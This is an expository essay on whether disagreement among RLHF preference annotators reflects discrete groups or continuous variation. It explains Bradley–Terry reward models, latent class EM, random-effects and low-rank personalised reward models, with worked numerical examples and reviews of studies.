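# Whether disagreement among preference annotators forms discrete groups or continuous variation

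## What preference annotators do and how their disagreement can be modelled

Once a large language model can produce fluent text, its developers pay people, known as preference annotators, to compare pairs of its responses. The developers then train the model towards the kind of response the annotators preferred. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Annotators often disagree, partly through carelessness or chance and partly because they want different things from an AI model. Researchers differ over how these preferences vary. People might fall into a few distinct groups with different tastes, vary by degrees with no natural dividing line, or form groups with a good deal of variation inside each. The answer affects whether a developer should train on everyone's choices at once, build a separate model for each group, or adjust to each person.

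### From choices to a reward model

In the basic task, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses, then picks the better response. The recorded choice is called a preference label. Details vary between datasets, and *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of responses, four annotators judge each pair, either declaring a tie or marking one response as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each score both responses for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the preference is inferred from the difference between the two scores. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

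A reward model turns such labels into a scoring rule for responses nobody has labelled yet. Developers often build one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, by taking a pretrained language model, removing its final output layer and adding a layer that returns a single number, the reward. The Bradley–Terry model then links rewards to choices. For responses A and B to the same prompt, with rewards r(A) and r(B),

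P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose A has a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that an annotator will pick A 69% of the time. Rewards of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same figure, so we can infer differences in reward from labels, but not its absolute level. Fitting the model means finding the reward function that gives the observed labels the highest probability. In practice, a training program sums the log probabilities of the labels and adjusts the model to raise the total. With the rewards above, a label for A contributes log 0.69, or −0.37, and a label for B contributes −1.17, so less probable labels have more influence on the fit.

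If ten annotators label this pair and seven choose A, the best-fitting reward difference for this pair alone is log(7/3), about 0.85. Under the Bradley–Terry model, all ten annotators share the same two rewards and each had a 70% chance of choosing A, so the three who chose B did so by chance. Seven people who would always choose A and three who would always choose B would produce the same labels, but the model cannot represent this possibility because it treats annotators as interchangeable. Wu (2026) points out in *Aligning to Illusions* that, under this assumption, a developer needs only one label per pair.

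### Why annotators disagree

The simplest source of disagreement is a slip, such as when an annotator misreads a response, misses a factual error or clicks the wrong button. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates these errors from cases where the instructions leave the right label open or the item contains too little information to decide. Retraining annotators can reduce careless errors, but it doesn't fix vague instructions.

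Ambiguous prompts produce disagreement even among careful people with the same tastes. One HelpSteer2 prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the model as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt for the user's input. Which response is better depends on what the user meant, which the annotators had to guess.

One person's judgements can also be unstable. When ten annotators in the memory study repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they took the same side in only 68% of them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, borrow two ideas from survey research to explain such instability. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to give one. A constructed preference is one a person assembles on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so a change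 of wording or mood may reverse it.

The last source of disagreement is lasting difference between people, such as a steady taste for short answers. Only this source bears directly on whether annotators form groups. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) similarly separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it cannot. A lasting difference need not be a difference in values, though. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. If each applied their own reading consistently, they would look like people with different preferences, but a clearer instruction might remove most of the difference.

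*Diverging Preferences* (2024) claims to be the first study of how much of each source of disagreement general preference datasets contain. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as contested when annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs on which every annotator gave a tie or only a slight preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better. The researchers then read samples of contested pairs and sorted the apparent causes of disagreement into ten categories.

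| Apparent cause | Contested MultiPref pairs | Contested HelpSteer2 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
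| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. The percentages also depend on the prompts. Safety refusals caused no disagreement in the HelpSteer2 sample but contributed to it in a sixth of the MultiPref sample. The annotators compared responses from models that are now several generations old, so the mix of causes may have shifted.

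Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual predilections and not from annotators' errors. Their evidence supports ruling out error better than it supports the role of individual predilections, because their method assigned causes to pairs of responses, not to individual annotators. For example, one pair of answers about gold and silver necklaces runs to 356 and 53 words, so annotators plausibly split over how much detail they like. But the pair can't show whether the annotator who chose the short answer would choose short answers again next week.

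### The mixing distribution

To let annotators differ, a modeller can give each one a personal set of parameters. Li, Zhang and Bing (2026), in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions*, set out the general form. Describe each response by a list of numerical features, and let d be the list of differences between A's features and B's. A person whose weights on those features are β chooses A with probability σ(d·β). The weights vary across the population according to some distribution G, the mixing distribution. The overall share of choices that go to A is then the average over everyone:

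p(d) = ∫ σ(d·β) dG(β).

The ordinary reward model is the special case in which G is concentrated at a single point. The dispute is about the shape of G when annotators differ.

A single feature, length, is enough to show the main possibilities. Let β be the weight a person puts on length, positive for people who like longer answers and negative for people who like shorter ones. Suppose A is one unit longer than B and 70% of labels favour A.

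G might consist of a few points. If 72% of annotators have a weight of +3 and the other 28% have a weight of −3, the larger group chooses the longer response 95% of the time and the smaller group 5% of the time, so annotators choose it 70% of the time overall. Everyone within a group has the same weight. Statisticians call this a latent class model. *MiCRo* (2025) applies the idea to preference data by assuming that each label comes from one of K hidden subpopulations, each with its own Bradley–Terry model. The modeller has to choose K, and a wrong choice adds error.

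G might instead be a smooth spread. With a bell curve that has a mean weight of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 2, the longer response also gets about 70% of labels. Roughly a quarter of annotators have negative weights and tend to prefer shorter responses, but no gap separates them from the rest, and many annotators have weights near zero and hardly care about length. Bell curves are convenient to compute with, but Li and colleagues warn that they fit badly when the true distribution is lopsided, has heavy tails or has several peaks.

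G might also have several peaks, with annotators spread around each one. If 73% of annotators are in a cluster centred on +3 and 27% are in a cluster centred on −3, with a standard deviation of 1 within each, the longer response again gets 70% of the labels. In this case, annotators form distinct groups but also differ within them. If the centres move close enough together, or the clusters widen enough, the two peaks merge into one.

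All of these populations produce the same 70%. A single comparison cannot tell them apart, however many annotators label it.

People can differ in how firmly they hold a preference without differing in its direction. One common extension of the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu and colleagues review, multiplies the reward difference by a number for each annotator that represents reliability or expertise. As long as that number is positive, every annotator ranks the responses in the same order, but some follow the ranking more closely than others. *MixDPO* (2026) likewise places a distribution over the strength of preferences. Finding this kind of variation does not show whether annotators favour different responses.

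Weights affect a choice only through the features on which A and B differ, so a dataset in which all responses are equally long holds no information about anyone's preference for length. Existing datasets have similar gaps. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 language models and looked for answers that expressed traditional values, or values centred on economic and physical security. They found none in 60–80% of the sets. Annotators who differ sharply on religion would look alike in labels collected from such sets.

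### Dimensions, groups and demographics

People's answers can vary along a dimension without the people forming groups, that is, sets of people who are close to each other and separate from others. Height varies this way, with no distinct groups of tall and short people, and the same can be true of preferences. Statisticians in clinical research also make this distinction. In the terms of *Beyond one-size-fits-all evidence*, a variable-centred analysis assumes one population and studies how variables relate across it, while a person-centred analysis allows for several subgroups with different parameters. A successful variable-centred analysis is not evidence that such subgroups exist.

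The study of 21 models also supplies a case in point. The same team had the polling firm YouGov recruit 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among responses written to express opposite values. The responses varied along two dimensions familiar from international surveys: traditional against secular-rational values, and survival against self-expression. People differed widely on both, and a substantial share landed in each of the four quadrants that the dimensions create. It would be easy to report four types of person. Yet the distribution of scores had a single peak, near the balanced middle, so the quadrants are slices of one cloud. (The scores are coarse. Each participant saw about fourteen prompts on the two dimensions together, and noise on that scale could blur two neighbouring humps into one.)

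The vocabulary of some models can cause the same confusion. In *PAL* (2024), a method for learning from varied preferences, each user's preference is a weighted combination of K prototypes. With two prototypes, one user's weights might be 90% and 10%, another's 55% and 45%, and any other split is possible. The prototypes are reference points, and there may be no user whose preference matches either one exactly.

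Demographic groups are different because the analyst defines them before looking at any answers. Suppose annotators in one country put an average weight of 1.0 on length and those in another an average of 1.8, each with a standard deviation of 2. With enough labels, the difference in averages would be clear. But a random person from the second country would favour length more than a random person from the first only 61% of the time, and the combined distribution would have a single peak. Xu and Jurgens caution against the ecological fallacy, which is inferring the views of a group's members from the group's average.

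Clusters based on how people label may also fail to match demographic groups. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, sorted 348 people who had labelled English tweets as sexist or not by how they labelled, and settled on three clusters. Membership had no significant association with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. It is doubtful that the clusters are discrete groups. Their members answered "sexist" 22%, 44% and 64% of the time on average, and dividing a single scale of readiness to say yes into three would produce the same pattern. Each set of six annotators also saw different tweets, so some of the difference in rates may come from the tweets. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, note more generally that a hidden component can predict people's comparisons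 well without matching any stable value, community or social group.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement among researchers is about what data can show. Li and colleagues draw on a result from the 1980s that when a modeller leaves the mixing distribution unconstrained, the best fit can be a finite set of points even if the population varies smoothly. Such a fit is therefore weak evidence of separate groups, and which tests on which data could provide stronger evidence is an open question.

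Psychologists, economists and survey researchers have looked for types of people for decades, and their findings give some idea of what to expect from annotators before anyone examines a preference label. Annotators might still differ from those findings, because they judge particular pairs of responses under particular instructions, and a preference for bullet points may not be distributed like a personality trait or a religious conviction.

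The practical dispute is over how to train reward models. If annotators form well-separated groups, a developer can fit one model to each group and assign a new user to the right one after a few questions. If annotators vary smoothly, any division into groups will assign some people with similar preferences to different models, and the developer has to decide whether that is worse than using one model for everyone.

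## The case for discrete groups

Annotators may form discrete groups because most people get their opinions in bundles from religions, ideologies and communities. Anyone who knows a stranger's view of divorce, for example, can often guess their view of blasphemy. If only a few bundles are common and most people adopt one more or less whole, annotators will fall into a few groups whose members favour similar responses across many prompts. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, trace differences in preference to background and upbringing, among other things. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, point to cultural, political and geographical influences that are hard to anticipate, which is a reason to look for groups in the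 labels instead of defining them by nationality or age.

The case for discrete groups depends heavily on people adopting whole sets of opinions, because opinions also correlate when people vary along a single scale from traditional to liberal.

Groups also have practical advantages. A developer can check which responses three reward models score highly, test each model and publish the results, but can't do this for a million models. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of powered exoskeletons for medical use. US regulators require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation for these devices, and a manufacturer would struggle to repeat them all for each wearer's own control program.

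With a short list of groups, a developer can also check whether the model serves any of them poorly. Chidambaram and colleagues train one language model per group, then combine them into a single model that minimizes the largest loss to any group. MaxMin-RLHF is also designed to help the worst-off group. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares training for several hidden types of people to moving from a single-winner election to a multi-winner one.

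Finally, most annotators give too few labels to support a reward model of their own, but like-minded annotators can be pooled. A hundred people with twenty labels each supply 2,000. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) show that with more groups, each group's reward model fits its members' tastes more closely but is noisier because it is based on fewer labels.

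### The latent class likelihood

Suppose there are K groups. Group k contains a share η_k of annotators and has its own reward function r_k. Annotator i has given m_i labels, and in label j chose response w_ij over response l_ij. If annotator i belongs to group k, the Bradley–Terry model gives their whole set of labels the probability

L_ik = ∏_j σ(r_k(w_ij) − r_k(l_ij)), with j running from 1 to m_i.

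Nobody observes which group the annotator belongs to, so the modeller averages over the groups, weighting each by its share, and then multiplies across annotators:

L = ∏_i Σ_k η_k L_ik.

This is the latent class likelihood. It corresponds to a mixing distribution made up of K points, where point k has weight η_k.

The sum over groups is taken after the product over one annotator's labels, so all of that person's labels must come from the same group. *MiCRo* instead assigns a group to each label separately, with probabilities that depend on the prompt, so one annotator's labels can come from different groups on different prompts.

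The latent class likelihood also requires a record of which annotator gave each label. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of estimators that covers most practical methods, anonymous labels cannot reveal how much people's rewards vary, however many labels there are. Pairs of labels from the same person can reveal this variation.

### Fitting the groups

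Modellers usually maximise this likelihood with expectation-maximisation (EM). *Latent Preference Bandits* (2025) traces its use with hidden groups and Bradley–Terry models to 1999. The algorithm starts from a guess at the groups' shares and rewards, then alternates between two steps.

1. In the expectation step, it calculates the probability that each annotator belongs to each group: γ_ik = η_k L_ik / Σ_h η_h L_ih, where h runs over all K groups.
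2. In the maximisation step, it sets each group's share to the average of its membership probabilities, then refits each group's reward to everyone's labels. Annotator i's labels count with weight γ_ik in the fit for group k.

The steps repeat until the likelihood stops rising.

In an example with two groups of equal size, annotators compare detailed answers with brief ones. Members of group 1 choose the detailed answer with probability 0.8, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.4. Members of group 2 choose it with probability 0.4, a difference of about −0.4. One annotator has chosen the detailed answer in three of four comparisons. The probability of those labels is 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024 under group 1 and 0.4³ × 0.6 = 0.0384 under group 2. Since the groups are equal in size, the annotator belongs to group 1 with probability 0.1024 / (0.1024 + 0.0384), or about 0.73.

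Now add three more annotators, who chose the detailed answer four times, once and never. After the first expectation step, the algorithm refits the groups. Group 1's share falls from 50% to 44%, its probability of choosing the detailed answer rises from 0.8 to 0.86, and group 2's falls from 0.4 to 0.22. A second expectation step then gives more decided memberships:

| Detailed answers chosen, out of four | Probability of group 1, first round | Probability of group 1, second round |
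|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

These probabilities depend on the assumption that everyone belongs to one of the two groups. At the original rates of 0.8 and 0.4, an annotator who chooses the detailed answer 75% of the time in the long run belongs to neither group. Yet if they choose it in 15 comparisons out of 20, the algorithm puts them in group 1 with a probability of 0.99. High membership probabilities therefore don't show that the groups are real.

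EM never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, but it can converge to a poor solution. Chidambaram and colleagues warn that the result depends on the starting guess, and they begin from a rough clustering of annotators. Other modellers run the algorithm from many random starts and check that the best solution appears repeatedly.

### Tests on real annotators

Shashidhar and colleagues tried grouping on real people, who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They adopt an algorithm from Park and colleagues that skips membership probabilities and places each annotator in the group whose reward best explains their labels. In the experiment, however, they split 21 annotators into two groups by their embeddings. Each embedding is a list of numbers that represents one annotator, and the researchers trained the embeddings alongside a reward model built on GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small language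 model from 2021. Annotators with similar tastes should end up with similar embeddings. The researchers then trained a separate reward model for each group.

Splitting the annotators into two groups improved predictions only slightly. A single model for all 21 people picked the summary that the annotator had preferred in 52.1% of held-out comparisons, when guessing would get 50%. The two group models were right in 53.2% and 52.7% of comparisons. The researchers did not compare these figures with a random split of the same annotators, so some or all of the improvement could be due to chance. They also did not try any other number of groups.

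The embeddings give little sign of groups. Each had 16 numbers, and the highest similarity the paper lists between two annotators is 0.45, on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. If the embeddings were random, about seven of the 210 possible pairs of the 21 annotators would exceed 0.45. The reward model barely beat guessing, so it probably learned little about anyone's taste, and the experiment is weak evidence either way.

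### Tests on planted groups

Other researchers have tested their methods on simulated annotators whose preferences they set. Chidambaram and colleagues combine EM with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. One of their tests used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each simulated person answered 32 questions by drawing at random from their country's results. For example, 84% of Mexicans in the poll supported using the army against drug traffickers, so each simulated Mexican supported it with probability 0.84, regardless of their other answers.

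The percentages came from real people, but this procedure removed every lasting difference between people from the same country. Real Mexicans who oppose using the army presumably share other opinions too, but the simulated ones differ from other simulated Mexicans only by chance. This guaranteed that the latent class model was correct. Even so, the best group model for each country was more accurate than a single model for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), but less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico.

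In Preference-based Reward Clustering (PREC), a robotics method from Kim and colleagues, users mark short clips of robot movement as good or bad instead of comparing two responses. PREC first learns a common description of movement from everyone's clips, ignoring the labels, and then uses it to learn the groups and their rewards together. After each expectation step, it assigns every user wholly to their most probable group. When it refits a group's reward, it gives members' labels full weight and everyone else's a weight of 0.05. This "leak" keeps small groups from overfitting to their few members.

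Kim and colleagues ran the tests on 30 scripted users instead of real people. Each user had personal weights on three features of movement, such as steadiness of posture and closeness to a target speed. The results support the argument about scarce labels. In one simulated environment, group models served users better than individual models when each user gave between 10 and 50 labels, but individual models did better on average at 500 labels per user. There was less support for the argument about neglected groups, because with few labels a single model for everyone did about as well as any other method for the worst-off 30% of users.

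A success of this kind shows that a method can find groups when they exist. It can't show that real annotators form groups, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would vary. In some of the PREC tests, Kim and colleagues gave the users weights that formed two or three groups, and in others they scattered the weights at random. They had PREC divide every population into two, three and five groups, and it did so each time, even when the weights were random.

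Pooling labels from similar people reduces noise even if preferences vary continuously and the boundaries between groups are arbitrary, so the argument about scarce labels is not evidence that discrete groups exist.

### Choosing the number of groups

Adding a group never makes the best fit to the training labels worse, so a modeller who looked only at the likelihood would keep adding them. One remedy is a penalty for complexity, such as the Bayesian information criterion:

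BIC = −2 log L + p log n,

where p is the number of parameters and n the number of annotators. The modeller picks the number of groups with the lowest BIC. If each group's reward has ten weights, an extra group adds eleven parameters, counting its share. With 1,000 annotators the penalty rises by 11 × log 1,000, or about 76, so the extra group has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 38 to earn its place. This works for small models. For a reward model with billions of parameters, the count in the formula means little, and modellers check predictions on held-out labels instead. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses this check on choices made by language models and finds that several rankings often predict better than one.

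Some methods can't show that there are no groups. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) sorts 115 frequent users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between models' answers, into three clusters by writing style. The number three came from silhouette analysis, which measures how much closer each person is to their own cluster than to the nearest other one, and so requires at least two clusters.

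With enough data, statistical tests can become useless for choosing the number of classes. *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* (2026) fits models with one to five classes to a million invented consumers. Every added class was a highly significant improvement, and the five-class model reproduced the data more closely than the four-class model. The researchers still chose four after weighing BIC, the solution's stability, class sizes and whether a fifth class would be meaningful. These criteria are sensible, but another team could weigh them differently and report five.

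Critics take this instability as a sign that the groups do not exist. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that group models depend on stable, coherent groups, which people's shifting preferences may not provide. It also argues that small groups have too few labels, while large ones hide differences among their members.

Those who use groups mostly argue that a model can be useful without being literally true. Chidambaram and colleagues concede that preferences "most likely lie on a continuous spectrum", but defend discrete types as a standard approximation in psychometrics, economics and recommender systems that is easier to interpret and to fit with limited data. Kim and colleagues treat the number of groups as a setting that the deployer chooses based on how strict the regulator is and how many models the company can maintain.

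This answer is reasonable, but it gives up the claim about communities and creeds that made groups plausible. It also weakens the argument from representation. If one fit produces three groups and another produces five, the same annotator, with the same labels, may belong to a neglected minority in one and a contented majority in the other. A developer who reports that every group is well served would then need to show that this holds when the groups are drawn differently.

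## The case for continuous variation

Annotators may instead differ only by degree. A person's taste for short answers could depend on their reading speed, profession, patience, first language and many other things, each raising or lowering it slightly. Suppose there are twenty independent influences of equal strength, each as likely to raise the preference as to lower it. About 74% of people will then have between eight and twelve influences favouring brevity, and only about one in 400 will have seventeen or more in the same direction. Most people will be near the middle, with gradually fewer towards the extremes.

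This argument depends on the influences being independent. If a religion or ideology determines many of them at once, people can cluster at the extremes instead, so the two views partly disagree about how often this happens. It seems more plausible for views on blasphemy than for preferences about bullet points. Supporters of continuous variation can also cite psychology, where taxometric analysis, which tests whether people differ in kind or in degree, has mostly supported differences of degree.

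If preferences vary smoothly, any boundary between groups will separate people who are nearly alike. Suppose a developer builds one reward model for annotators with positive weights on length and another for those with negative weights. When one response is a unit longer than the other, annotators with weights of +0.1 and −0.1 choose the longer one 52% and 48% of the time. Yet they get different models, and the annotator at +0.1 shares a model with someone whose weight is +3.

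Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, object that predefined groups can overlook "intra-group variability". *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025), which groups people by preference, acknowledges that people in one cluster may have "similar but not identical preferences" but assumes identical ones for simplicity. On the continuous view, a developer should look for what *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls "a user's position in preference space".

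### Random effects and preference strength

The simplest continuous model gives each annotator a personal number, called a random effect, and assumes that these numbers follow a bell curve. For the weight on length, annotator i has

β_i = μ + u_i, where u_i ~ N(0, τ²).

Here μ is the average weight in the population, u_i is the annotator's deviation from it, and τ is the standard deviation of those deviations. The modeller estimates μ and τ from everyone's labels, then uses them to help estimate each u_i. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) similarly adds annotator-specific parameters to a Bradley–Terry model, to smooth clinicians' judgements on mental health questions while preserving the differences between them.

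Random effects can also describe how people use a rating scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, analysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated models' responses from 0 to 100. Raj predicts annotator j's rating of a response with reward r as α_j r + β_j, where the offset β_j captures how generous the annotator is and the slope α_j captures how far apart they place good and bad responses. (In this formula β is an offset, not a weight on a feature.)

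An annotator's offset and slope are poor measures of taste because, when the annotator compares two responses, the offset cancels out and a positive slope leaves their order unchanged. Including them therefore improved Raj's predictions of ratings but left the share of correctly predicted choices at 68.3%. Raj also checked whether six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, explained the differences between annotators. Only gender had a significant effect, and it accounted for less than 2% of the variation in offsets. This is evidence against using demographic groups to predict how people rate, but not against the existence of hidden groups.

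In *MixDPO*, where preferences vary in strength, the probability of choosing A is

P(A preferred to B) = ∫ σ(β(r(A) − r(B))) dG(β), with β > 0.

If A's reward is one unit higher, A has a 62% chance of being chosen at a strength of 0.5 and an 88% chance at a strength of 2. The researchers tried lognormal and gamma distributions, which both allow only positive values. They list the lack of variation in direction as a limitation.

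The fitted spread of strengths narrowed quickly on Anthropic HH, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, but stayed wider on PRISM and on Community Alignment, a multilingual dataset with many value-laden prompts. The researchers take this spread as a measure of how much preferences vary in a dataset. But their method draws a new strength for each comparison and ignores who made it, so a wide spread could come from differences between prompts as well as between people. In comparisons judged by GPT-4-Turbo rather than people, training the small language model Pythia-2.8B with a gamma distribution of strengths instead of a fixed strength raised its win rate against a baseline from 51% to 62% on PRISM, but lowered it from 69% to 58% on Anthropic HH.

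### Shared rewards with personal weights

A model that allows people to disagree about which response is better must vary the direction of preferences as well as their strength. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), Poddar, Wan and colleagues trained a network to map a few of a person's labels to a position in a continuous space, with a measure of uncertainty. This position represents the person's taste, and the reward model takes it as an extra input. However, *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes cases in which the method fails, with the position carrying no information about the user.

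Low-rank reward models have a simpler structure. They build each person's reward from a few reward functions that everyone shares:

r_i(x, y) = Σ_k w_ik φ_k(x, y), with k running from 1 to K.

Here φ_k(x, y) is the score that response y to prompt x gets under shared reward k, and w_ik is how much person i cares about that score. The idea comes from recommender systems, which use a few shared dimensions of taste to predict how a viewer will rate a film they haven't seen. A table with a row for each person and a column for each response would be far too large to fill in, but if every row is a combination of the same K rows, a few labels per person can be enough to estimate the rest. A table with this structure is called "low-rank".

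LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, replaces the final layer of a pretrained reward model with one that returns K numbers. Training fits this layer together with each person's weights on those numbers, which must be non-negative and sum to one. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces reward factorization, which uses the same formula but allows negative weights.

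Suppose there are two shared rewards, brevity and warmth, and a user writes that an employer has just rejected their job application. Response A is a two-line list of next steps that scores 2 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth. Response B offers three sympathetic paragraphs and scores 0.5 for brevity and 2.5 for warmth. Three users who weight the two rewards differently would rank the responses as follows.

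| User | Weight on brevity | Weight on warmth | Reward for A | Reward for B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.85 | 0.70 | 76% |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 52% |
| Chloe | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 2.10 | 21% |

Ana and Chloe clearly disagree, while Ben has almost no preference. The ranking flips at a brevity weight of about 0.57, so this pair splits any population into people who favour A and people who favour B, even if their weights vary smoothly. The threshold also varies from pair to pair. If response B's warmth score rose to 3.5, the ranking would flip at 0.67 and Ben would side with Chloe. Annotators can therefore appear to split into two groups on every contested pair without forming lasting groups.

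None of these users can dislike warmth, because LoRe doesn't allow negative weights. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, point out that a model with this restriction needs a separate shared reward for the opposite taste, such as one for a cool, detached tone. (They also found that a bug in data preparation had inflated LoRe's published accuracy.)

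The rewards learned in training don't come with labels like "brevity", so Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe theirs from high-scoring and low-scoring responses. It gave descriptions such as "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". But different sets of shared rewards can produce identical predictions if the weights are adjusted to match, so these descriptions don't necessarily identify the basic components of human taste.

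### Learning a new user's weights

Once the shared rewards are trained, a developer can hold them fixed and estimate only the K weights for each new user, a handful of numbers even when the reward model has billions of parameters. The user compares some pairs of responses, and the developer finds the weights that make those choices most probable. This is ordinary logistic regression, with the differences in shared rewards as the inputs.

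A user's choice between two equally warm responses can't help estimate how much weight that user puts on warmth. Shenfeld and colleagues pick each new pair of responses so that the user's choice is as uncertain as possible given their earlier choices. In tests on simulated users, 15 pairs chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

The researchers also tried the method on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer compared 15 pairs of responses, which the researchers used to estimate that person's weights. Each then made 15 choices between GPT-4o's default answer and a version adapted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). This is encouraging for such a short questionnaire, especially as the shared rewards came from simulated users. But the volunteers did not compare their own version with one adapted to somebody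 else, so some of the gain may come from changes that most people would like.

With only a few labels, the best-fitting weights can be absurd. If a user picks the briefer response in all five comparisons, and the pairs differ only in brevity, the probability of those choices keeps rising as the weight on brevity grows, so the best fit is infinite. Most people with such a record presumably have a fairly ordinary liking for brevity and happened to choose the same way five times. A sensible estimate therefore lies between the user's own labels and the population average. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and the standard formula is

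estimate = ω × (the person's own estimate) + (1 − ω) × (the population average), where ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

V is the sampling variance of the estimate from the person's own labels, which falls as they give more, and τ² is again the variance between people. Suppose the average weight on brevity is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between people, and a new user's own labels suggest a weight of 0.9. After 5 labels, that figure might have a standard error of 0.4. Then ω is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.16), or 0.2, and the combined estimate is 0.58. If the user's labels still suggest 0.9, the combined estimate rises to 0.70 after 20 labels and 0.82 after 80.

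The methods shrink the weights towards different values. Shenfeld and colleagues penalise large weights, which shrinks them towards zero, meaning indifference. Eldagla and colleagues write each person's weights as the population average plus a personal deviation and penalise the deviation, so someone with no labels gets the average.

Raj's study measures how much partial pooling reduces error on real people's ratings. With one offset and slope for everyone, the typical error was 25.5 points on the 100-point scale. Fitting each of 1,394 people separately reduced it to 23.7, and partial pooling reduced it to 23.3. Partial pooling began to beat the shared fit at five ratings per person, while separate fits needed about twenty to match the shared fit. Most of the gain came from the offsets, so it mainly reflects differences in how generous or strict raters are. The gain also doesn't show that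 the differences are smooth, because partial pooling can help whenever people differ and labels are scarce.

### Few dimensions and few types

Low-rank models work only if a few shared rewards can describe most people's preferences. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, report that 21 categories capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences between people. They asked GPT-4o to suggest why the voter had preferred the winning response in each of 18,319 Chatbot Arena votes, then had it merge the 4,469 distinct reasons into 230 categories. They kept the 21 that applied to at least 1% of votes. The most common were clarity (48% of votes), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%).

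The 89% figure is the share of the 4,469 suggested reasons that fall into the 21 categories. It doesn't measure variation between people, because the researchers did not follow individual voters or estimate how much weight each person put on each category. As a check, the researchers showed 50 people some of the votes and asked why the original voter might have chosen as they did. The 50 people picked "other reason(s)" only 8% of the time, which suggests the categories cover most of the reasons people would give. But if nearly everyone valued clarity to the same degree, clarity would explain many votes and almost no disagreement.

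Shenfeld and colleagues offer more direct evidence on the number of dimensions. On PRISM, using more than six shared rewards improved predictions little when each user had given 40 labels. However, most of those labels came from language models simulating PRISM's participants, and real people may differ in more ways.

Even if a few dimensions are enough to describe how people differ, people can vary continuously along each one, as they do in height, rather than falling into a few types. If a person could care about each of 21 categories less than average, about average or more than average, there would be over ten billion possible combinations.

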